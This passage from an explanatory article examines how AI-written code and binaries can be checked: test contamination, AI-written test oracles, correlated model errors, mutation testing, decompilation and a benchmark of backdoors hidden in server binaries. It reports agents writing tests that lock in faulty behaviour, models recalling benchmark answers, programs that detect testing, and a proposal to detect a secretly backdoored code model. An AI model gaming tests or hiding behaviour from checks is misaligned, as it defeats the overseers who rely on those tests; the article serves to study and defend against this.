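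Published tests can also end up in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified withheld its tests from the model during each task, but the projects and their repairs were public. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the task, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from the project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention.

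*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the best score on the benchmark had reached 97% and the testing firm Vals AI had archived the benchmark as saturated. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so the best model must have passed most of them. It may have been good at guessing what the tests required, but it had probably also seen some of the answers.

Keeping tests private, as Cognition does for FrontierCode, slows this down. If the binary has a reference implementation, a better remedy is to draw new random inputs after the AI has finished and use the reference to compute the correct answers. The AI cannot have fitted its program to inputs that did not exist yet, so the 3/n bound applies again. New inputs don't help with triggers, which escape tests because they are rare. They also don't help if the reference is wrong, or if the program detects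 that it is being tested and behaves differently.

StrongDM, which has dropped human code review, relies on hidden tests more than most. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out a process in which scenarios help guide the agents. Each scenario describes something a user would do and what should happen. StrongDM hides the scenarios from the agents that write the code, so that these agents can't write code merely to satisfy the scenarios.

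That is a sensible precaution, but the agents keep working until the results converge, so the scores give them some information about the scenarios. To know how good the software is, StrongDM would have to keep adding new scenarios or hold some back for a final check. Stanford Law School objects that a team building security software has come to treat human review as an obstacle instead of a safeguard. That worry is reasonable, because software that controls access can work correctly in every scenario and still let the wrong person in on an input that no scenario tests.

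## Can AI write the tests?

Writing a test means choosing the inputs, writing the harness that runs the program on them, and deciding what the right answers are. AI can do the first two jobs with little risk of false assurance, because people can measure how good the inputs are and check that the harness works. The third is riskier, because a wrong expected answer can make a faulty program pass.

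The third job is also where AI fails most often in *TestPrism* (2026), in which two experts examined 286 failed attempts by AI to write tests. In 50% of them, the tests wrongly passed or failed a program. In 34.6% the tests left out important behaviour, and in 15.4% they malfunctioned.

### Inputs and the harness

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide the work of writing tests between AI and people. For each of 224 programming-contest problems, one AI agent wrote scripts that generated ordinary, extreme and deliberately awkward inputs, and another checked that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules. The expected answers came from solutions that people had written. On average, the tests ran 96.7% of the lines in those solutions and detected 86.1% of the small faults that a tool planted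 in them. The researchers improved the few weak sets of tests by hand. The same arrangement would suit a binary that has a readable reference implementation.

Finding an input that exposes a particular fault is harder than finding a valid one. *VIBEPASS* (2026) told leading models that a program contained a fault and asked for a test to expose it. The inputs were valid 86.4% of the time, but only 61.3% of the tests distinguished the faulty program from a correct one. Still, a weak set of inputs is easy to recognise. If an AI proposes a thousand pairs for the midpoint function and no pair adds up to 2³² or more, one line of code can detect this by counting the pairs that do.

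A tester can also easily detect a broken harness by running it on one program that should pass and one that should fail, such as versions A and B. If both get the same result, the harness can't distinguish correct code from faulty code. Passing both is more dangerous than failing both, because faulty code would be accepted.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), AI agents wrote small web services and other agents tested them. The researchers' harness called every test without its arguments, so 282 tests failed on every program, including the reference implementation. One of the agents whose code had supposedly failed pointed out the cause and left its correct program unchanged.

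### Where the expected answer comes from

Suppose a customer has version B of the midpoint function and asks an AI to write tests for it. The AI can run the function and record what it returns, or it can work out the answer from the specification. For one pair of numbers, the two methods produce these tests:

```python
assert midpoint(4294967295, 1) == 0            # recorded from version B
assert midpoint(4294967295, 1) == 2147483648   # worked out from the specification
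```

Version B passes the first test and fails the second, while version A does the opposite. Recorded answers and old programs used as oracles are both reasonable ways to detect unwanted changes in a program that people already trust, but nobody has a reason to trust a new binary yet.

AI often writes tests that check what the code does instead of what it was meant to do. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found this tendency when it had models supply the expected results for tests of existing code, according to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026).

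Charoosaei and colleagues then measured how much harm this does. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries, keeping only faults that the libraries' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of its tests required the faulty behaviour and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. In one case, the planted fault made an ordinary call to SciPy raise an error, and the model wrote a test that passed only if the error occurred.

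The procedure made this outcome more likely because the model could revise each test up to six times to make it pass on the faulty code. But existing test-generation tools work in much the same way. After all the later changes in the study, 83% to 91% of the bad tests still required the faulty behaviour.

AI-written tests find more faults when the AI writing them can't see the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that AI models had written and asked five models for tests. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code. Both figures are low partly because the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to find.

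Giving models the description as well as the code hardly helped, because they seemed to rely mainly on the code. Having the model reason first or check its own tests did not help either. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests, but they found fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description alone. Tests written from the description alone often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others, so their advantage probably came from more accurate expected answers.

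The effect also appears with real faults. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2025, on 318 faulty methods from Java projects. When the models saw the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests required the faulty behaviour and 2.98% exposed it. When they saw the repaired code, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. The models that wrote the most fault-finding tests from repaired code also tended to write the most tests requiring the faulty behaviour from faulty code, so using a more capable model does not solve the problem.

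As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues had the AI describe what the code was probably meant to do, then write the tests from that description alone. This raised the share of tests that exposed faults to 4.50%. When they gave it the faulty code along with the description, the share was only 3.17%.

Newer agents still make these mistakes. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) evaluated agents that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found evidence in 11.1% of the runs that the agent had kept a badly formed oracle to the end. The finished tests could pass while preserving an error in the code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that in real projects, agents' tests are more likely than people's to contain a check on the result, which is encouraging, although a test can also check for the wrong result.

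All of these studies used source code. An AI that reads a disassembly, or runs a binary to see what it returns, could make the same mistakes, perhaps more easily without names or comments. But an AI that tests a binary only needs to know how to call it, so hiding the code does no harm.

An AI that writes tests from the specification can still get the expected answers wrong, for example by calculating midpoints in 32-bit arithmetic. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that a written description of the intended behaviour improved AI-written tests, but that people still had to check the expected answers.

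### When the code and the tests share a mistake

Suppose an AI writes wrong code in 10% of tasks, and its tests would miss a fault in 10% of tasks. If the two problems are unrelated, wrong code gets through in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of tasks. But if the tests miss the fault in half of the tasks where the code is wrong, 5% get through. For 1,000 tasks, the two cases look like this:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
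|---|---|---|
| Code wrong, tests miss it | 10 | 50 |
| Code wrong, tests catch it | 90 | 50 |
| Code right, tests would have missed a fault | 90 | 50 |
| Code right, tests would have caught a fault | 810 | 850 |

Both columns contain 100 tasks with wrong code and 100 with inadequate tests, so measuring the code and the tests separately would show no difference between the columns. Yet five times as many faults get past the tests in the second column.

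Engineers faced this problem long before AI. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of a missile-defence program, written by programmers at two universities who did not communicate. Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

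In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 48 programs that passed the original entry test of 200 cases. On a million new inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

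Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

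Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. The remaining failures are hard to remove by voting, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one. If three AIs each wrote a midpoint function and two of them wrote version B, the majority answer for the midpoint of 4,294,967,295 and 1 would be zero.

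Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern across twelve models. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting among programs from the same model achieved the smallest share of the possible gain. Shared failures were also more common on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, where the midpoint function overflows.

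Models share mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially the more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong answers, so these figures probably overstate how often models would make the same mistake in programs. Some programming mistakes are common, though. Bloch and Bentley both wrote binary searches that add two indices before halving the sum, which can overflow.

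*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues from this kind of evidence that if models from the same family write and review code without an outside specification, the two together may miss almost as many errors as either would alone. The argument is sound within its limits, but experiments have not shown that a model is especially bad at testing its own code. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) had models repair programs after a software library changed, then ran every model's tests on every model's repairs. On average, 16.1% of wrong repairs passed tests written by the same model, and 18.7% passed tests written by a different one.

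The ability of the test writer mattered more. GPT-5.6-luna wrote valid tests for 71 of 73 tasks, compared with 30 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Extra sets of tests soon stopped helping. With one set written blind, 8.9% of wrong repairs got through. A second set reduced this to 5.4%, and a third only to 5.3%. This would be expected if the remaining faults came from test writers reading the task in the same way.

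### Comparing programs when nobody knows the answer

Several AI-written programs can still help find faults, even if they are a poor substitute for an oracle. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) proposes comparing the text of the programs to detect an AI that someone has secretly trained to insert malicious code. Several models each write a program for the same request, and each model then calculates, token by token, how likely it would have been to write each of the others' programs. A program's score is the average of −log P over its tokens and over the other models, where P is the probability of a token given the ones before it. The user keeps the program with the lowest score, which is the one whose tokens are most probable, on average, according to the other models.

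McDanel's two conditions are that the models come from different enough origins not to share the same hidden weakness, and that the malicious part is large relative to the whole program. The second is a serious limitation for binaries. Suppose each byte is one token and normally has a probability of one half, which contributes 0.693 to the average score. One altered byte with a probability of one in a thousand contributes 6.908. In the 11 bytes of version A, it would raise the score from 0.693 to 1.258, a clear rise. In a program of 14.7 KB, the size of Fateev's hand-written engine, it would raise the score only from 0.693 to 0.694.

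The proposal includes no experiments, and it measures how familiar a program looks rather than what the program does. Version B would probably score well because so many people have written it.

In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) ask the same model for several programs and compare their outputs on the same inputs. Incoherence is the probability that two of these programs, picked at random, give different outputs on a random input. The error is the probability that one randomly picked program gives a wrong output on a random input.

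If two programs for the same task disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that they disagree, called incoherence, is therefore at most the sum of their chances of being wrong, or twice their average error. For example, two programs that disagree on 30% of inputs must be wrong on at least 15% of inputs on average. We can calculate this minimum without knowing any of the right answers.

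Suppose an AI writes version A half the time and version B the other half. Two of its programs will be different versions half the time, and the two versions disagree on almost half of all pairs of numbers. Incoherence is therefore about 25%, which proves that the error is at least 12.5%. The true error is about 25%. But if the AI writes version B every time, incoherence is zero and the error is almost 50%.

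Valentin and colleagues tested the method on short Python tasks from the MBPP and HumanEval benchmarks, with 16 models, ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. It detected errors in 69% of the MBPP tasks that had any and 66% of the HumanEval tasks that did. When all the programs agreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. With GPT-4o, generating 50 programs per task instead of 10 raised detection on MBPP from 72% to 81%.

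There were no false alarms, and the inequality rules them out as long as each input has only one right answer. Many tasks allow more than one. Two correct sorting programs may put items with equal keys in different orders, and a test that accepts only one of those orders would add a requirement that nobody stated, as *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out.

Because the method only runs the programs, it should work just as well on binaries. It may be most useful for choosing which inputs people should check. For example, an AI could write ten midpoint functions and report that they return different results for 4,294,967,295 and 1. A customer could then work out the correct answer with a calculator.

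### Testing the tests

Programmers often judge tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written tests with nearly equal coverage and found that they differed greatly in their ability to detect faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when AI writes tests from faulty code, coverage is a poor predictor of whether the tests will find the fault.

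Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes copies of a program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of copies that fail at least one test. With a binary, the tool can change the bytes directly. The table shows the results for four altered copies of version A, tested with the four pairs from the earlier Python harness and one new pair in the last column.

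| One-byte change to version A | 13 and 6 | 7 and 7 | 2³¹ and 2³¹ | 2³² − 1 and 2³² − 2 | 2³² − 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND becomes OR (21 to 09) | caught | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Addition becomes subtraction (01 to 29) | caught | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Sum goes to the wrong register (01 to 03) | caught | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Shift preserves a minus sign (EF to FF) | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |

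The four original pairs look sensible, and they expose version B. But none of them detects the last change, which turns version A into the function for temperatures. The two kinds of shift differ only when exactly one input is 2³¹ or more, and none of the original pairs meets that condition. An AI that identifies this gap can easily propose the fifth pair.

Some changes don't affect what a program does. For example, replacing the bytes 31 F7 in version A with 33 FE encodes the same instruction differently, so no test of the program's answers can detect the change. Testers have to leave copies with such changes out of the score, and recognising them can take a lot of work.

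Sion and April describe ACH, a Meta system that combines mutation testing with AI. It generates faults of a particular kind, then writes tests that catch them. Charoosaei and colleagues note that Meta also judged the tests by whether its engineers accepted them. An earlier Meta tool, TestGen-LLM, kept a test only if it built, passed reliably and increased coverage. Most of the AI's attempts failed at least one of these conditions, but a test that records version B's zero could meet all three.

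A perfect mutation score doesn't mean that the expected answers are right. If an AI records many of version B's answers as the expected ones, the resulting tests will catch almost any fault planted in version B, but they will also require the wrong answer for every pair that overflows. Mutation testing shows whether the inputs and checks can detect a change in the code. To keep errors like these out of the expected answers, people need to control what the test writer sees and when it writes the tests.

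Sion and April tested whether a separate test writer helps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. A fresh copy of the model then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and later with the code in view. All three services were correct. To compare the tests, the researchers used 46 faults they had chosen before the experiment, 32 of them written by two other AI models. Each fault was a small change to a correct reference version of a service. The original tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the fresh copy's tests detected 95.4%.

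The builder often implemented a detail correctly without testing it. For example, a payment request carries a key so that a repeated request won't charge the customer twice, and that key should belong to the user, not to one login session. The builder got this right, but its tests did not detect a planted fault that tied the key to the session. Tests that the fresh copy wrote from the specification alone caught most of the faults it detected.

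GPT-5.5, from a different company, detected only 85.1% when it replaced the fresh copy. The experiment compared just one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester, but the result is consistent with the finding in *Accepted but Wrong* that using a capable test writer matters more than using one from a different company. A new conversation with the best available model seems a better choice than a weaker model from another company.

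More tests also bring more wrong ones. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the separate test writers' tests checked for something that the specification did not require. A program normally has to pass every test, so a single wrong test can reject a correct program. If 1% of tests are wrong, a set of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong test. Even after Sion and April corrected their harness, the fresh copy's tests rejected a correct program in 8 of 15 cases. Somebody has to decide whether the test or the program is right in each dispute.

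Finalizing the tests before the AI writes the code prevents the code from influencing them. *CodeMeepo* (2026), a system for moving programs to new platforms, uses acceptance tests that exist before the work starts and that its agents may not edit. The agents see how many tests pass and fail, along with a diagnosis of what is wrong. The same rules would suit a binary's tests, which should also stay hidden for the reasons given in the previous section.

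People still have to approve what the tests demand, and a short list makes that practical. Sion and April propose a "Verification Contract", which states what someone must demonstrate before the software's release. An AI can draft it, but a person approves it before any code exists. For the midpoint function, it could be this short:

- Both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295, never negative.
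- For every pair, the answer m satisfies `0 <= a + b - 2*m <= 1`.
- The midpoint of 4,294,967,295 and 1 is 2,147,483,648.
- The function writes nothing to memory and makes no requests to the operating system.

The length of the list depends on how much the customer asks for, not on the size of the binary. A customer whose data includes temperatures would also object on reading the first line. In Sion and April's experiment, testers who started from the specification raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs, but they missed others, such as whether an administrator may read everyone's documents. The experiment did not include contracts, so it gives no evidence about how well people would review them. People would need to read an AI-written formal specification just as carefully before relying on a proof.

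### How teams check AI-written code

Robert C. Martin, author of the well-known programming book *Clean Code*, wrote on 23 July 2026 that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents" (quoted in full in Seemann, 2026, *Releasing AI-generated software*). Martin said he would lose the agents' productivity if he read the code. Instead he relied on unit tests, scenarios in a plain-language format called Gherkin, quality metrics, coverage measurements and mutation testing, and he had very high confidence in the result.

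That confidence could be justified if Martin wrote the scenarios or read them carefully, because they state the right answers in words. Coverage and mutation testing can't make up for wrong answers in the scenarios. Martin's agents, like StrongDM's, wrote source code, so he could still go back to reading it.

Seemann reports that Martin had already pulled back from using this arrangement by October. Seemann doesn't say why, so this isn't evidence that the tests had failed. Seemann is fairly sympathetic to the original idea because people who read code have always missed faults, and he thinks AI-run development only has to do better than people do. But he expects courts to hold whoever approved a release responsible for it, regardless of who wrote the code.

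Most teams say they haven't gone as far as Martin did. LeadDev, which runs conferences for engineering managers, surveyed 377 people in the United States and Europe. According to Inc. Russia, 82% said staff still review most or all AI-written code by hand. But 58% said reviewers understand only the general idea of the code, and 11% said reviewers mainly check whether it runs and passes automatic tests. About 47% said their companies have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote.

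These are people's descriptions of their own workplaces and may be flattering. In the popular open-source projects discussed earlier, most of the agents' changes had no recorded review, although such projects differ from companies.

TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports bleaker findings from TestMu AI, a software-testing company. The company found that 81% of teams had merged AI-written code they didn't fully understand, and that 41% used automated checks before merging. Teams that had a second AI judge the code were more likely to ship code they didn't understand (29% compared with 15%). Teams with the most AI-written code may also be the most likely to use an AI judge, so this doesn't show that the second AI made them careless. TechRadar gives no sample size, and TestMu AI has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need more testing.

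BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, surveyed 705 developers in August 2026, and 67% said they were spending more time checking AI's work than a year earlier. Few companies seem to know whether the checking helps. In LeadDev's survey, 22% of respondents said their companies track how many faults turn up after release, fewer than the 30% who said their companies track how many tokens their AI systems use.

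## Can AI translate a binary back into something people can read?

Most companies in LeadDev's survey still have people review AI-written source code. If an AI could translate a binary back into source code, people could review that too, and perhaps notice behaviour that no test had covered. This kind of translation, called decompilation, is decades older than today's AI. AI has made the decompiled code much easier to read, but it is often wrong in ways that a reader can't see.

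### What a decompiler can recover

Without the source code's names, comments and types, a reader may see that a program reads four bytes, but not that they hold a price. Compilers also rearrange code, for example by copying a short function into every place that calls it. *SoK*, a review of AI source recovery by Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), points out that many different source programs can compile to the same machine code, so no tool is guaranteed to recover the original.

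*Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of `hash_find`, a function that looks up an item in a table. Compiling and then decompiling it changes its name to `func5` and turns the expression `gap_get(h->data, index)` into `func1(*(_QWORD *)(a1+8), v3)`, which fetches a value stored eight bytes past the address `a1` and passes it to another function with a meaningless name.

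A rule-based decompiler such as Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, starts by disassembling the binary. It rewrites each instruction in a simpler notation that spells out all its effects, then splits the code wherever a jump starts or lands and maps which pieces can follow which. A piece that can lead back to itself is part of a loop, and a piece with two possible successors is usually an `if`. The decompiler also traces each value from the instruction that produces it to the instructions that use it. Finally, it guesses types from how the program uses each value and prints something close to C. For version A of the midpoint function, the output would look roughly like this:

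```c
uint FUN_00101000(uint param_1, uint param_2)
{
  return (param_1 & param_2) + ((param_1 ^ param_2) >> 1);
}
```

The names are placeholders, but the type `uint`, an unsigned integer, is informative. The decompiler can infer it from the byte EF, which selects a shift that ignores minus signs. If the byte were FF, the decompiler would probably treat the numbers as signed, and a reader could tell that this was the function for temperatures. Version B would decompile to `(param_1 + param_2) >> 1`, and an engineer who knew that a `uint` has 32 bits could spot the overflow.

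### Code that never had source code

Decompilers assume, as CodeSurfer/x86 does, that machine code looks like a compiler's output. An AI has to follow the usual conventions only where its program interacts with other software. Elsewhere it could pass values in any register or jump into the middle of another function, and a decompiler might then misidentify where a function begins or miscount its inputs.

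We can only infer that decompilers would do worse on such code, because the large tests of decompilers all used compiled programs. An AI that learned machine code mostly from compilers' output may also imitate that output. Still, some evidence supports the inference. Kohli and colleagues note that non-standard calling conventions can make rule-based decompilers fail. AI is also much worse at recovering source code when the original language wasn't C. In one of their experiments, 47% of recovered C functions passed their tests, compared with 1% to 13% for C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada. Many of the C++ and Rust functions compiled but had the wrong inputs or outputs, so the tests couldn't call them.

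The strongest guarantees also depend on knowing which compiler produced the binary. *DeCompCert* (2026) presents a decompiler with a proof of correctness, but it handles only code that the CompCert C compiler generated for 64-bit ARM processors.

### Reading the bytes without a decompiler

George Xenos and Sotiris Giannopoulos tried working without a decompiler. In their paper *Programming in the Machine Code Space* (2026), they gave GPT-6.1 Sol only a program's bytes in hexadecimal, according to the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it. The model could not run commands, open files or revise its first answer.

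One of the programs was ministat, a small utility from the free operating system FreeBSD. The model worked out the program's options and found an anomaly, which FreeBSD's bug tracker records as number 300580. Ministat's source code is public, so the model may have partly remembered it, and ilsoftware.it notes that nobody can tell how much of the result came from memory. The model also recognised a 4,608-byte piece of Windows malware as a loader for remote code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached a similar conclusion but misidentified more of the system functions the malware called.

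The researchers then asked the model to add features to a word counter, an encryption tool and a simple ledger without making the files larger. All three programs passed the researchers' tests. This is better evidence that the model understood the code than a description would be, because a model that had misread the code would probably have broken it.

None of the programs was larger than about 70 KB, because hexadecimal uses many tokens. The researchers estimate that 10 MB of code would take about 24 million tokens. At that rate, a 14.7 KB program like Fateev's hand-written engine would take about 35,000, which is easily manageable, but a 100 MB program would take 240 million.

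For larger programs, it makes sense to run a decompiler first. Kohli and colleagues gave mid-sized models the same functions in hexadecimal, assembly, Ghidra's internal notation and Ghidra's C-like output, and the C-like output gave the best results on every measure. How the model gets the decompiled code can matter too. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) found that models with downloadable weights understood two programs better when all the decompiled code was in the prompt than when they had to fetch it through a tool. For the leading closed models, the difference was not significant.

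### Looking for backdoors

A readable translation would be especially useful if it revealed behaviour that nobody had asked for. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could find such behaviour. They added backdoors, which give an attacker secret access, to real server programs such as the web server lighttpd. The agents received the binaries without source code and could use Ghidra and a similar tool, Radare2. In most tasks, the agents had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor.

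The backdoors were fairly obvious to human experts. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro found 44%. Models reported a problem in clean binaries 28% of the time.

One backdoor made the web server lighttpd run any command sent in a request header called `X-Forwarded-Debug`. Random tests would almost never send that header. Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor within five minutes by listing which libraries could run system commands and then decompiling the function that contained it. The library still included the function's name, `li_check_debug_header`, which helped the model identify the backdoor. A binary that an AI wrote from scratch might contain neither function names nor the information needed to make such a list.

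In dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified that it ran a command. It dismissed this as probably a normal feature of dnsmasq, without checking where the command came from, which was a stranger's network packet. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake with one of the servers. It reported that a setting for storage time let attackers run commands, and described in detail how, but the source code only read the setting as a number.

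Quesma's results page for the benchmark, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, now covers 33 tasks and 26 models. The highest detection rate is still 49%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also raised false alarms on 17% of clean binaries. GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting detected 46% with no false alarms. The page doesn't include the newest models, which would probably do better.

False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. In a set of 1,000 binaries with one backdoored binary, a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates would flag about 170 clean binaries and have an even chance of missing the backdoored one. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. By the 3/n rule, a tool would have to check about 300,000 clean binaries without a false alarm to support a claim that it meets that threshold.

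### Fluent and wrong

Suppose a customer asks an AI to translate version B into Python, and it returns this:

```python
def average(a, b):
    """Return the average of two numbers, rounded down."""
    return (a + b) // 2
```

The translation is a clear, correct midpoint function, but it doesn't behave like the binary because Python's whole numbers don't overflow. A reviewer who approved it would have missed the overflow, which is the only fault in version B.

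The same thing happens with real security flaws. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) collected 287 functions with known vulnerabilities. They decompiled each function, compiled the result and ran it on an input that made the original crash. LLM4Decompile, an AI system that rewrites Ghidra's output, produced 183 versions that compiled. The crash had disappeared in 25 of them, but it never disappeared with Ghidra's own output.

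Liu and colleagues also tested 291 ordinary functions from public projects. Of Ghidra's translations, 75% compiled and 74% behaved like the original on every input. After LLM4Decompile rewrote them, 90% compiled but only 62% behaved like the original, so checking only whether the code compiled would wrongly suggest that the AI had improved it.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to AI systems inventing details. When Ghidra can't determine a type, it prints a placeholder such as `undefined4`, so the reader knows the type is missing. AI systems tend to replace the placeholder with a plausible type, field or function. Among translations that compiled, 53% of those with invented parts behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the others. DeGPT, a system that makes smaller edits to Ghidra's output, avoided most of these errors.

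Most of these systems use small, specialised models, but leading models make similar mistakes. In *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, Leith (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the format of messages that iPhones send to Apple. The models read Apple's machine code as assembly and had to recover the number, name and type of every field in a message. Claude got wrong or missed 1,069 of the 7,788 fields, and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,980. A few mistakes accounted for most of these fields, because an error in one part of a format can make everything below it unreadable.

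The formats were internally consistent, so the errors were hard to notice. For example, Claude got 128 fields wrong only by confusing signed and unsigned numbers, which makes no difference until the value reaches 2³¹. Checking the formats against real messages would have missed almost 90% of the wrong fields, because those messages used only 10.9% of the fields that Leith could compare, and both models were right about more than 94% of those.

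### Compiling the translation and comparing it

A translation is more trustworthy if someone compiles it and compares the result with the original binary, but often it won't compile. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (Yoda, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 19,625 attempts to recover the source code of 318 programs from OpenWrt, free software for internet routers. Only 13.9% of the results compiled. Three general-purpose models, mostly from 2025, each produced code that compiled about 18% of the time.

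Yoda and colleagues also gave each result a score for "behavioural similarity", but they calculated it from the text of the code, by looking for missing error checks and comparing the order of calls to other functions. A high score doesn't mean that the program behaves correctly, or even runs. In 700 cases, code that didn't compile scored at least 0.8, which is higher than the average for code that did.

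Recovering one function at a time is easier. Kohli and colleagues compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor with various settings, which gave 45,000 samples. In the best system, Agent4Decompile, 58% of the recovered functions passed their tests. It repairs its code after trying to compile and run it. The pass rate was 35% for FidelityGPT, which produced the most readable code. Both ran on a mid-sized open model, Gemma 4 31B, so a leading model would probably do better.

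Once a translation compiles, differential testing can compare it with the binary, but the ready-made tests are often too weak. Liu and colleagues examined 12,133 translations that had passed every test supplied with their benchmarks, and 4.9% gave different results from the original on inputs from a fuzzer. One function, `decode6`, converts a position into coordinates on a grid divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. None of its ten supplied tests reached the last band. Two AI translations passed all ten, but on 100 new inputs one agreed with the original only 70 times and the other only 66. One of them had replaced a division with a multiplication that could overflow. A reviewer reading that translation would have found a fault, much like version B's, that wasn't in the binary.

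Testers can generate many inputs and still almost certainly miss a well-chosen trigger. A translation can show them which values to try. If the recovered source compares an input with 2,718,281,828, they can test that number. But an AI may leave such a comparison out of its translation, so testers should also search the disassembly for unusual constants.

Equivalence checking tries to prove that two programs give the same result on every input. Dramko and colleagues built Faultless, which compares an AI's translation with the output of a rule-based decompiler. It works through both functions with symbols in place of numbers, then checks that they return the same values, make the same changes to memory and call matching functions under the same conditions. It matches loops by showing that they start in the same state and that each pass does the same thing. The code doesn't have to compile.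 On realistic functions, 90% of the checks took less than a second.

Faultless answers either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent". The second answer doesn't mean that the translation is wrong, because no tool can settle every case. The first also has limits:

- The rule-based decompiler may have misread the binary, in which case both versions could be wrong in the same way.
- Faultless sometimes has to assume that two differently named global variables are the same one.
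- It can treat integers as ordinary mathematical numbers. In that mode, version B would be equivalent to a midpoint function that never overflows.
- Names and comments play no part in the proof. A function called `check_password` could accept every password and still be a faithful translation.

A wrong name in decompiled code can mislead a reviewer as badly as a wrong instruction. Abusabha and Hwang (2026) warn in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* that analysts who rely on incorrect decompiled code may reach false conclusions about a program. An AI-written binary never had names, so a decompiler can't get them right by recovering the originals.

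Kohli and colleagues used a stricter comparison, compiling each translation with the original compiler and settings and checking whether the bytes matched the original exactly. Agent4Decompile's translations matched for 22% of functions. An AI-written binary has no original compiler, so an exact match would be mostly luck. The customer could instead discard the binary and run the compiled translation. Any remaining difference from the binary would then be an ordinary bug in a program that people can read, though it might run more slowly.

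### Having AI build the tools

Leith graded the two models' answers against the output of Extractor, a program that Claude had written to recover the message formats. To test Extractor, Leith compiled messages whose formats were already known and required the program to recover them exactly. Because Extractor follows fixed rules, its success on known examples is good evidence of how it will do on new ones. Leith then checked its output against published formats and real traffic. In 413 cases Extractor and one of the models gave different answers, and the binary showed that Extractor was right every time.

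*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits took this approach much further in an audit of the Miden virtual machine, a simulated computer for blockchain transactions. Miden runs a program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly, which others can check without running it again. Its core library includes handwritten cryptographic routines in Miden assembly, a language that the auditors had never seen and that had hardly any tools.

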